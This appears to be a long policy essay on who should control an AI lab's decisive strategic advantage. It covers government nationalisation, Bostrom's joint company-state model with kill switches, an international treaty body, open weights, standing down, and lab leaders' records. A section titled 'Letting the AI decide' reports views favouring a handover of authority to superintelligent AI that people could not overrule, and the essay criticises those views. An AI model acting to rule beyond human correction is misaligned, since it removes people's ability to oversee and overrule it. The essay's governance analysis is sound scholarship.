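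4. If the project is a company, its AGI will by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. In the first case, autocracy is likely. In the second, the chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or simply start ignoring them.
5. Even if the company's rules hold, its largest shareholders end up with power over the world. Democratic government is the best way of managing political power that anyone has tried, and governments have much more legitimacy than companies. It would therefore be better for a government to lead the project.

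The fourth step is more plausible than it sounds. A board can dismiss a chief executive today because other people act on its decision: staff stop taking their orders from the old chief executive, the bank changes the signatories, and a court will enforce the result. If AI systems do the company's work and obey only the chief executive, the board's vote may have no effect.

The second step is much less certain. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how fast, how long-lasting or how concentrated such an explosion would be. They also think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to.

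One difficulty with the recommendation in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) is that a government project, unlike a company, has no stronger institution above it. Other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but within its own borders the government would answer only to its courts and voters. A footnote in the version posted for discussion acknowledges that favouring government projects might increase the chance of extreme concentration of power, because governments have fewer checks on them than companies do. The paper claims only that the possibility of a world government counts in favour of a public project, and leaves open whether it outweighs other considerations.

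They reply partly that private control wouldn't last. If a company gets there first, they expect its government to intervene anyway, which would produce a government project set up in haste and without other countries. Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion. If a government project was coming, he wanted it to start early enough to allow a couple of years for tightening security, briefing officials and merging the labs.

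If a lab's leaders expect the government to take over within a year whatever they do, part of their decision is when to hand over power. Refusing now would only delay the transfer, and officials would then receive the power in a crisis, with less idea of how to use it safely. If the leaders think a takeover is unlikely, this argument gives them no reason to hurry, and they have to compare the government with themselves as holders of that power.

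### Why more than one government

MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer several democracies to run the project together. Their footnotes include a simple model of why. Suppose that a democratic country's leader has a 20% chance of being someone who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If n countries would have to go along with the attempt, and their leaders' inclinations are independent, the risk is

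P = 0.2^n

With one country the risk is 20%, with two it is 4%, and with four it is about 0.16%. These figures assume that each country's risk is 20% and that the risks are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since authoritarian politics can spread from country to country. In the formula, n is the number of countries whose agreement an autocrat would need, which may be fewer than the number that signed the treaty. If all the data centres are in the United States and an American president could seize them without the other countries' agreement, n is 1 and the risk is 20%.

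Handing a decisive strategic advantage to the US government also raises a problem of legitimacy. Even a perfectly accountable US government would answer only to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, while the advantage would affect everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless oppose giving every country a say. They doubt that the United States would agree, and fear that pushing for it might lead Washington to proceed alone. They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%.

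They want the members' votes weighted and fixed in advance. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed votes would become unfair as populations changed, so they also want the whole arrangement to be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did.

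### Spies, and who would run the project

A lab can't use or hand over an advantage that someone has stolen. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

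Former intelligence officers described how a lab might lose its lead at the last moment. If China saw that the lab was close to superintelligence, it could steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the lab's further work, and give the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. The lab's leaders might go on believing that they were ahead. China's government could also learn of an American lab's progress before the US government does, because US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

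The buildings were vulnerable too. On a visit to a data centre, one operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris valued the facility at $2 billion and wrote that cheap additions could prevent the simplest versions of the attack. They understandably withheld the details and the names of most of their witnesses, so readers can't check the more alarming claims.

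Aschenbrenner thought that security alone required a government project, since no private company could withstand all-out Chinese espionage. He had in mind extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and state protection for the data centres. But a state can protect a company without running it, just as the police guard banks without deciding who gets a loan. Harris and Harris wanted better security for the labs even if the United States never started a national project, and much of what they proposed would leave the companies in charge of their models. The evidence on spying therefore strongly supports government help, but it is a weaker argument for government control. Help and control would be hard to separate in practice, though, because whoever controls site access and security clearances has a good deal of power over the staff.

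Harris and Harris consulted officials from dozens of departments and agencies about who should own a national project. If a single department had to oversee it, they thought it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The military and intelligence agencies would support it.

Most of the specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, didn't think the government could run such a project well day to day. So the labs would do the technical work, while the department supervised it and closely monitored security, whether the AI was still under control, and the chain of command. Officials would also need to talk directly to researchers. Dozens of people in the labs and the government had complained to them that the labs' policy teams filtered what officials heard.

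This division of labour answers the complaint that civil servants can't build AI, but it leaves much of the practical power with the lab. Supervisors who depend on the lab's engineers to explain the model will find it hard to overrule them. Harris and Harris's plan needs a department with enough experts of its own to know when the lab's account is incomplete.

### The demand for public ownership in 2026

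In 2026 the American left made a different case, based more on ownership than on national security. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would apply to companies with annual AI sales above $200 million and that the Republican Congress was unlikely to pass it.

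The shares would go into a public fund. According to Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes a passage in which Sanders also wanted the public to have as many seats on each company's board as the other owners, but it recommends a different remedy.

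With exactly half the votes, the public could block a company's decisions but couldn't force any, which is closer to sharing control than to transferring it. The public would also have to act through the board and the shareholders, whom MacAskill and Hadshar think a chief executive with AGI could ignore. Sanders's commission might have real influence over an ordinary AI company but very little over one whose leaders had a decisive strategic advantage.

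Much of the argument was about money. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argued that the public should own AI because companies had built it from humanity's collective work, and that any bailout of the industry should mean nationalisation. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors gave up on them. A lab in that position would be far from having a decisive strategic advantage.

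The journalist Spencer Ackerman came closer to the question of power in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be allowed to keep. His argument is close to Aschenbrenner's, though their politics are very different.

Some socialists thought public ownership would not be enough. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a nationalised industry, and describes workers as perhaps the largest stakeholders in AI's future. A third article in the magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), rejects nationalisation altogether, arguing that AI is designed to cheapen labour and would continue to do so under a new owner. Meyerson (2026), a democratic socialist, pointed out that President Trump had already taken public stakes in companies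 such as Intel and U.S. Steel. He recalled an old socialist's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company", though making it serve the public was harder.

### Who would receive it, and whether anyone could take it back

A lab that hands its models to the government has to give the weights and passwords to particular people, in a particular department, who answer to a particular president. Other parts of the government, such as Congress, the courts and the state governments, might get nothing. Harris and Harris, who favour a well-designed project, warned that an official appointed for four years to oversee it might end up with more power than any leader in history. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note objected that a few officials could turn the AI to their own benefit, just as a few executives could. The reader accepted that existing forms of government work to some extent, but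 nobody has tried them where elected officials could seize so much power so quickly.

A transfer would also be hard to reverse, because the lab can't demand the weights and the engineers back once a government has them. A lab that keeps its models this year can still hand them over next year, if it hasn't lost its lead or been raided. This gives leaders who are unsure a reason to wait. But waiting leaves them with the power in the meantime, and the longer they wait, the greater the risk of the hasty takeover that MacAskill and Hadshar fear.

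The best argument for a transfer is that voters can remove a bad government, whereas most people have no way to remove a bad chief executive. The argument holds even if officials are no wiser or kinder than lab leaders, as long as an election comes in time and the winner gets control of the models. If a century's worth of technological progress takes ten years, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts, a four-year presidential term covers forty years' worth. A president who received a decisive advantage soon after taking office would have most of the term to make the next election irrelevant.

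Elections also bring new people to power, and not all of them will be better. MacAskill and Hadshar assume a 20% chance that any given leader would want to be an autocrat. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five successive leaders would want to be one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Even if the first leader to receive the models uses them well, a successor might not.

The case for a transfer is therefore strongest when the checks are already in place. Harris and Harris argued that nobody could fix an excessive concentration of power afterwards. They wanted the project's designers to settle in advance how many people must independently approve a major decision, who can remove a compromised leader, and when the project has to stop. A lab's leaders could insist on such terms while they still have the weights to bargain with. But a private company would then be dictating terms to an elected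 government, which is what Thompson objected to.

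## The case for sharing control or standing down

Handing a decisive strategic advantage to a government may be better than the lab keeping it, but the rest of the world would still be under someone else's control. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, argued that a project does something wrong by becoming strong enough to take over the world, whatever it intends to do next. Countries, organisations and individuals that had some say over their own future would lose it, perhaps very suddenly. Some might like the results, but the project would not have needed their agreement.

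The Ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* can give its owner control of the world, and it corrupts people who try to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think AI is evil in this way, and he expects it could do a tremendous amount of good. He also sees nothing wrong with winning people over to your values or earning money by selling them things. So he wouldn't object to a lab that grew by selling a good product, at least until its growth put everyone else at its mercy.

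### Why a kind master is still a master

The argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Pettit thinks people are free only when nobody *can* interfere with them at will, whereas a more familiar view requires only that nobody does. A slave whose kind master never gives an order suffers no interference, but still has to keep the master happy because the master's mood could change.

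For Pettit, interference doesn't dominate people if they control it, for example through laws they can contest and change. A parliament that sets taxes limits what people can do with their money, but the taxpayers can vote it out.

Good intentions and promises don't keep a lab from dominating others in Pettit's sense. If nobody could punish its leaders for breaking a promise, everyone else depends on their continued goodwill. Even a lab that froze its best model would dominate others, as long as it could unfreeze the model whenever it liked.

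This argument may not persuade someone who cares only about results. They might accept a little domination if a benevolent ruler would cure most diseases. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers pointed out that such a person has another reason to refuse the power, since nobody should trust themselves not to be corrupted by it.

Cotton-Barratt explains the corruption as a loss of social pressure. Most people want some good things and some selfish ones. Society rewards decent behaviour and punishes selfish behaviour, and because it is hard to fake decency all the time, many people find it easier to become fairly decent. But nobody can do much to reward or punish someone with great power, and subordinates hide bad news from them. Every unethical step towards power also needs an excuse, which makes the next step easier. People willing to take such steps are also more likely to gain power.

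This is plausible, but Cotton-Barratt reached it by thinking it through and asking language models about the main theories, not by studying powerful people. He also mentions a counterargument, that a completely secure ruler might behave better than one under threat because they would no longer have to do anything unethical to keep power. Nobody has ever been that secure, so the idea is hard to check.

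He meant the essay to be one-sided. When a reader complained that it barely mentioned the dangers of spreading AI more widely, he changed the opening to make that worry clearer. Those dangers matter for every alternative to a single holder.

### Joint control by a company and a state

The simplest way to add a second party is to leave the AI in a company and give the government the power to stop it. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a version of this, in which one or more AI companies would sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments and citizens of rival countries. The host government, probably the United States, could block a product, halt development until the company met safety standards, and vet its technical staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to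 sell their shares.

Bostrom thinks this might create "a kind of dual veto", because the company and the government would both have significant power. A nationalised project would need only the government's consent.

The government might break its promises once the company became valuable enough, so Bostrom suggests several ways to make seizure difficult. The company could put some of its data centres abroad. Influential people could own shares, so that they would lose money if the government confiscated them. Other countries could also hold a remote kill switch. For example, nine countries could each have a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while at least four messages arrived. It would then take at least six countries withholding their messages to shut the data centres down.

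Bostrom argues that share ownership would also be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and the other 95.8% of humanity had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Stock ownership is therefore slightly more equal, though both distributions are very unequal.

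That comparison covers share ownership, but votes could be far more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all of the 1,000-vote kind, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Ideally, Bostrom would spread the votes widely too. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would support the model only if existing owners' shares were first massively diluted or redistributed, which those owners would presumably resist.

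The main difficulty is that a government can't veto something it doesn't know about. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or stationing officials inside the company. In 2026 the United States was doing less. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says that September's White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Politicians who own shares would also have a reason to protect the company from costly safety rules as well as from confiscation.

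Bostrom generally answers critics by asking what the realistic alternative is. His model resembles how the labs already work, uses existing company law and could start immediately. But he designed it for the period before full superintelligence. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its shareholders and regulators, so the officials and kill switches would have to be in place before it gained that advantage.

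### An international body

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes sharing control among several governments, on the model of the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to the paper, the United States had a large technological lead and could have built the network alone, but chose to share it. Congress set up an American company for the purpose in 1962, and the founding countries signed an interim agreement in 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%.

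The example shows that a country with a big lead may share it voluntarily. But the United States had particular reasons to do so. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system would have spoiled, and it needed ground stations in other countries, which a lab or government with a decisive strategic advantage would not need.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI, but warns that many of the details are surely wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would agree not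 to carry out frontier training runs outside the project.

Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the equity, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut the remaining countries off from trade in AI. The founders would invite China to join, but not as a founding member, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not agree to that.

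| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join | 10% |
| For sale to later members, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes are based on equity, though companies and individuals get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. Major decisions include what rules the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

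The requirement that six founders agree restrains the United States more than the requirement for two-thirds of the votes. If companies and individuals bought all of the 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The United States would still need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block it.

Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. That protects the weights in storage, but they have to be decrypted on the machines that run the model, and half of those machines would be in the United States. All the founders would therefore have kill switches. An American government determined to seize the project would try to disable the switches first, so this protection depends on the other founders noticing in time to use them.

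Forethought expects the United States to join because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. Forethought admits many of these threats are far-fetched today, but thinks countries would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. By then, though, they might have only months to negotiate a treaty.

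Another worry is that a committee of countries would be slow and bad at keeping secrets. To avoid the slowness, Forethought proposes giving the allies a say on only a few decisions and letting the United States run things day to day, but this doesn't help with secrecy. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop its technology spreading, and that this alone might rule the project out.

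The project would also exclude most of humanity from real influence, which Forethought calls unjust but accepts to keep the project feasible. Cotton-Barratt says that even a large coalition of nations may lack legitimacy if its citizens haven't agreed to it, and that agreement is hard to get when AI is improving quickly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) would give that decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. Such an assembly might have a better claim to speak for the world than nine governments, but it would need others' police and engineers to enforce its decisions.

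### Giving the capability to everyone

Someone who fears control of AI by any small group may prefer that no one control it. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto for "personal superintelligence" that, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, presented wide access as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give people who defend software more tools.

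Cotton-Barratt explains how wider access might restrain power by imagining three Rings instead of one. Three AI projects would have to compete for customers, who would become more capable themselves and could then demand evidence that the models weren't secretly loyal to their developers. The projects could also punish one of their number for behaving badly, which would restore some of the social pressure that a single holder escapes. He still worries that the three might collude.

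How much power a lab transfers depends on what it gives away. If it publishes the model's weights instead of only selling access, it can't cut anyone off afterwards. Even then, people with large data centres could run many more copies than people without them, and the lab might have kept a stronger model for itself.

The danger of open models is misuse. If one person in a million would use a model to cause a catastrophe, and a million people have it, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 63%. With ten million people, it is nearly certain. Supporters of open models reply that defenders would have the same tools. That is a good reply where defence is easy, as when a software fix reaches millions of computers overnight, but a poor one where an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender has to protect everybody.

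Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them if the optimists turn out to be wrong. Open release was already a practical question in 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download. Amodei responded by calling for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips, but not a blanket ban on open models. As long as the best open model is roughly level with the best closed ones, no lab has a decisive advantage to share. If a lab did have one and published its weights, it would be giving away something much stronger than Kimi K3.

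### Standing down

A lab's leaders could refuse to use their model, or delete it, but other labs would keep building theirs. This differs from Tolkien's story, in which several wise and powerful characters refuse the Ring, and destroying it ends the danger because nobody can make another.

A pause can last only about as long as the lab's lead. A lab that is eight months ahead can stop for at most eight months before the next lab catches up, and for less if spies or departing staff have passed on its methods. The second lab's leaders then face the same choice. As Bostrom notes, a close rival also leaves the frontrunner little time to test its safeguards.

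That is an objection to standing down alone and doing nothing else with the time. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time while AI was rapidly improving itself could be "hugely valuable". It wants its international project to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down when it matters. Forethought would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for that control. But to a rival, a project that builds a huge lead to pause later looks just like one racing to win.

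The alternative is for everyone to stop together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. Axios reported that Sam Altman wanted the government to control both the tools and the decision to use them. A lab with a decisive strategic advantage could make its rivals stop without the government or these tools, but that would mean using the advantage instead of standing down.

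Leaders who stand down also have to decide what to do with the model. If they freeze it, they keep something to bargain with, but everyone else still depends on their restraint. If they delete it, they give up most of their power over others, along with their best means of persuading anyone else to stop.

### Letting the AI decide

Some people would trust a well-designed AI more than any company or government. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. A product slide from several years earlier, which came out in litigation, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

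Amodei's public position is more limited. He said in February 2026 that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources as one possible future. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that the phrase behind his title, from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, now suggests a powerful AI that loves humanity and rules it as a benevolent dictator. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

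Executives at other AI companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Principle may not be their only motive, since both men compete with Anthropic and Mills reported that some in the industry feared such talk would feed a public backlash.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, developed the objection in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The title is his term for a belief, widespread in the AI industry, that machines will end up running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that Ball thinks people share this belief because it seems inevitable, not because they like it. He argued that they have overestimated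 how fast AI displaces people. He thought that anyone who held the belief five or ten years ago and heard what today's AI can do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

That is decent evidence about speed, but it can't show that displacement will never come. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong, and said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, many of liberalism's basic principles might "have to go out the window".

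Letting an AI decide who gets what, with no way to overrule it, is closer to appointing a ruler than to switching to self-driving cars. Supporters of handing over decisions make the driving comparison because it makes sense for people to drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer. But safety on the road is easy to measure, and the public can still change the traffic laws or ban the cars. By Pettit's standard, an AI that no one could overrule would dominate people even if it were kind.

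Cotton-Barratt allows that concentrated power might be less worrying if it were held by an AI that reliably acted in humanity's interest, though he doubts that anyone could be confident of this. Also, if a lab's leaders write the rules that the AI follows and then hand it control, they have used the advantage themselves and made their choices harder to undo. Forethought's plan at least gives several governments a say in those rules.

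### Speed, reversibility and consent

The options differ most in how fast a lab could carry them out, whether anyone could undo them, and how many people would have to agree. The entries below are rough judgements and include direct use and transfer for comparison.

| Option | How fast | Can anyone undo it? | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Days for a cyberattack, years for commerce | Commerce, while the state is still stronger; coercion, hardly | The lab's leaders |
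| Transfer | Weeks or months | Only if the government agrees | The lab's leaders and a few officials |
| Company and state | Immediate under existing law, slower with treaties and kill switches | Yes, until either side can overpower the other | The company's board and the government |
| International body | Two years for Intelsat's interim agreement, eleven for its permanent one | Members can renegotiate if none has seized control | Nine governments to found it, six for each major decision |
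| Publishing the weights | Hours | No | The lab's leaders |
| Standing down | Immediate | Yes if the model is frozen; retraining if deleted | The lab's leaders, and every close rival if it is to last |
| Letting the AI decide | Immediate | Only while people can overrule it | The lab's leaders |

Requiring more people to consent prevents some mistakes and causes others. Suppose a company and a government each wrongly approve 10% of harmful uses and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree lets through only 1% of harmful uses but blocks 19% of good ones. Requiring six independent parties with the same error rates to agree stops almost all harmful uses but blocks nearly half of the good ones. This is a good trade if a single harmful use could be catastrophic, but a bad one if the blocked use is a repair that would have stopped somebody else's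 attack.

The number of people who must consent to an option has little to do with the number it affects. Publishing the weights would affect everyone and nobody could reverse it, yet one lab's leaders could do it in an afternoon. Freezing the model is just as quick and much easier to undo, so leaders who were unsure would do better to freeze it first and negotiate afterwards. With a lead of only a few months, though, they would have far less time to negotiate than the two years Intelsat's founders needed to reach an interim agreement.

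## What lab leaders have said and done about holding such power

Leaders of frontier AI labs have been discussing such power for more than ten years. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all said in some form that no single person or company should have complete control of it. These statements alone are weak evidence of what they would do, because a leader who intended to keep the power would probably make them too.

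Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given leader would share a decisive advantage. If 95% of leaders who would share it say so publicly, and 80% of those who would keep it also say they would share it, hearing the statement raises the chance only to 54%. If instead the leader gives up something valuable to limit their own power, which 40% of the sharers but only 10% of the keepers would do, the chance rises to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why such actions deserve more weight than essays and interviews.

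### Musk and the other founders of OpenAI

Early plans for OpenAI let a few people, whom no one outside the project had chosen, decide how to use or release its technology. In June 2015, about six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a foundation that would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. By November, the plan was for OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

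OpenAI's founders first argued seriously about control in 2017, when they realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Their private emails are better evidence than their public statements, because the founders were trying to settle the matter rather than impress anyone. But OpenAI (2024) chose which of these emails to publish while Musk was suing it.

In July 2017 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk a three-stage plan. OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of that year and a business making AI and hardware from 2018. The third stage was "Government project (when: ??)". So at least one founder expected the work to end up with the government.

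Over the next two months they negotiated the terms of the business. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that Musk seemed fairly immovable on owning 50–60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted to appoint four directors, with three seats for the other founders. As more investors and independent directors joined, the board would grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Musk would then have a quarter of the votes, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with. He thought that if everyone else on such a board opposed him and the other founders, "we should probably lose."

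A quarter of the votes is a fairly modest demand, but Musk might never have come down to it, because another of his rules required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one. On a board of seven, two objections would have kept a newcomer out, so Musk's four directors could have preserved their majority indefinitely. The other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would only have kept Musk in control.

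On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led much of the research, wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake by nearly accepting a structure that gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared that as the company made real progress he would decide to keep control, whatever he intended at the time. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one.

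Musk apparently argued that the others' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on course to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual in it.

They also admitted that they hadn't thought seriously about success because doing so had seemed "hubristic". They had let the prospect of money in two or three years affect their decisions, and had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI in the long run. Altman had held firm on that question, but they didn't fully trust him either. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was really his main motive, and how it connected to his political goals.

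Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for their startup. His demands could be innocent, since large investors often want control and he was going to be by far the largest in the first round. But when the others refused his terms, he didn't accept a smaller share of the power. He proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, stepped down as co-chair in February 2018, and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

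He has since used the same figure about Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, enough to be influential but not so much that nobody could overrule him. On an earnings call in October 2025 he said he worried that shareholders might remove him after he had built a "robot army". He wanted a "strong influence" over it, but not control. The following month Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that could raise his holding to about 25%.

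Musk has been unusually consistent. He accepts in principle that others might outvote him, but he will not build something very powerful if they might also push him out. He therefore seems unlikely to hand such power to a government unconditionally. An arrangement that gave him a permanent seat would suit him much better.

### Altman and the ring

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April 2026, Altman responded with a personal blog post. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as writing that AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things". The only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he wanted OpenAI to have a voice but not all the power, and the democratic system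 to stay in control. He was also proud of having resisted Musk's attempt to take sole control of OpenAI.

Later that month he set out the company's position in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that either a handful of companies could control superintelligence or people could hold power in a decentralised way, and he much preferred the second. He said OpenAI would resist the concentration of power, and that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI so that they were "not just made by AI labs". He expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further.

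These principles leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. "Not just" gives the labs a share of the decisions without specifying how large. OpenAI plans to spread power by getting AI to as many people as possible, but millions of people could use its products every day while its leaders still held a decisive advantage. Altman also reserved the right to change the principles, for example in periods when OpenAI might have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient. He promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI changed them.

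Altman has expressed some sympathy for the idea of a government building AGI. When a user on X asked him in early 2026 about possible nationalisation, he replied that it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this didn't look likely. In June, according to a headline in Fortune, he spent an hour with Bernie Sanders discussing public ownership of AI. Neither required him to give anything up, since no government project is about to start and the meeting with Sanders was private and not binding.

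OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence, because the company had something to lose. In May 2015, Altman assured Musk that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argues that OpenAI has consistently fought legislatures instead. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier AI companies, which the governor vetoed. During the debate over SB 53, a later California bill requiring companies to be more open about safety, OpenAI sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported the bill.

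OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 weighs against Altman's words. The bill was mostly about disclosure by companies, and a leader who wants the democratic system in control can hardly object to legislators finding out what the labs are doing. But a leader can want democratic control and still oppose a particular bill, since a bill can be badly written, and Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 too. OpenAI has also sometimes supported restraint. It publicly backed the petition for tools to slow AI down, and Noahpinion quotes Altman as telling an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

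### Does OpenAI's promise to stop competing still stand?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most specific promise any major lab has made about giving up a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The Charter also committed OpenAI to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power".

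Altman left the promise to step aside out of his new document, *Our principles*, but OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which contains the promise and was still on its website in June 2026. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in April when it reported, based on the omission, that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep its Charter public. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its nonprofit. To settle the state's concerns, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, therefore counted the Charter's promise to stop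 and assist among the commitments that survived.

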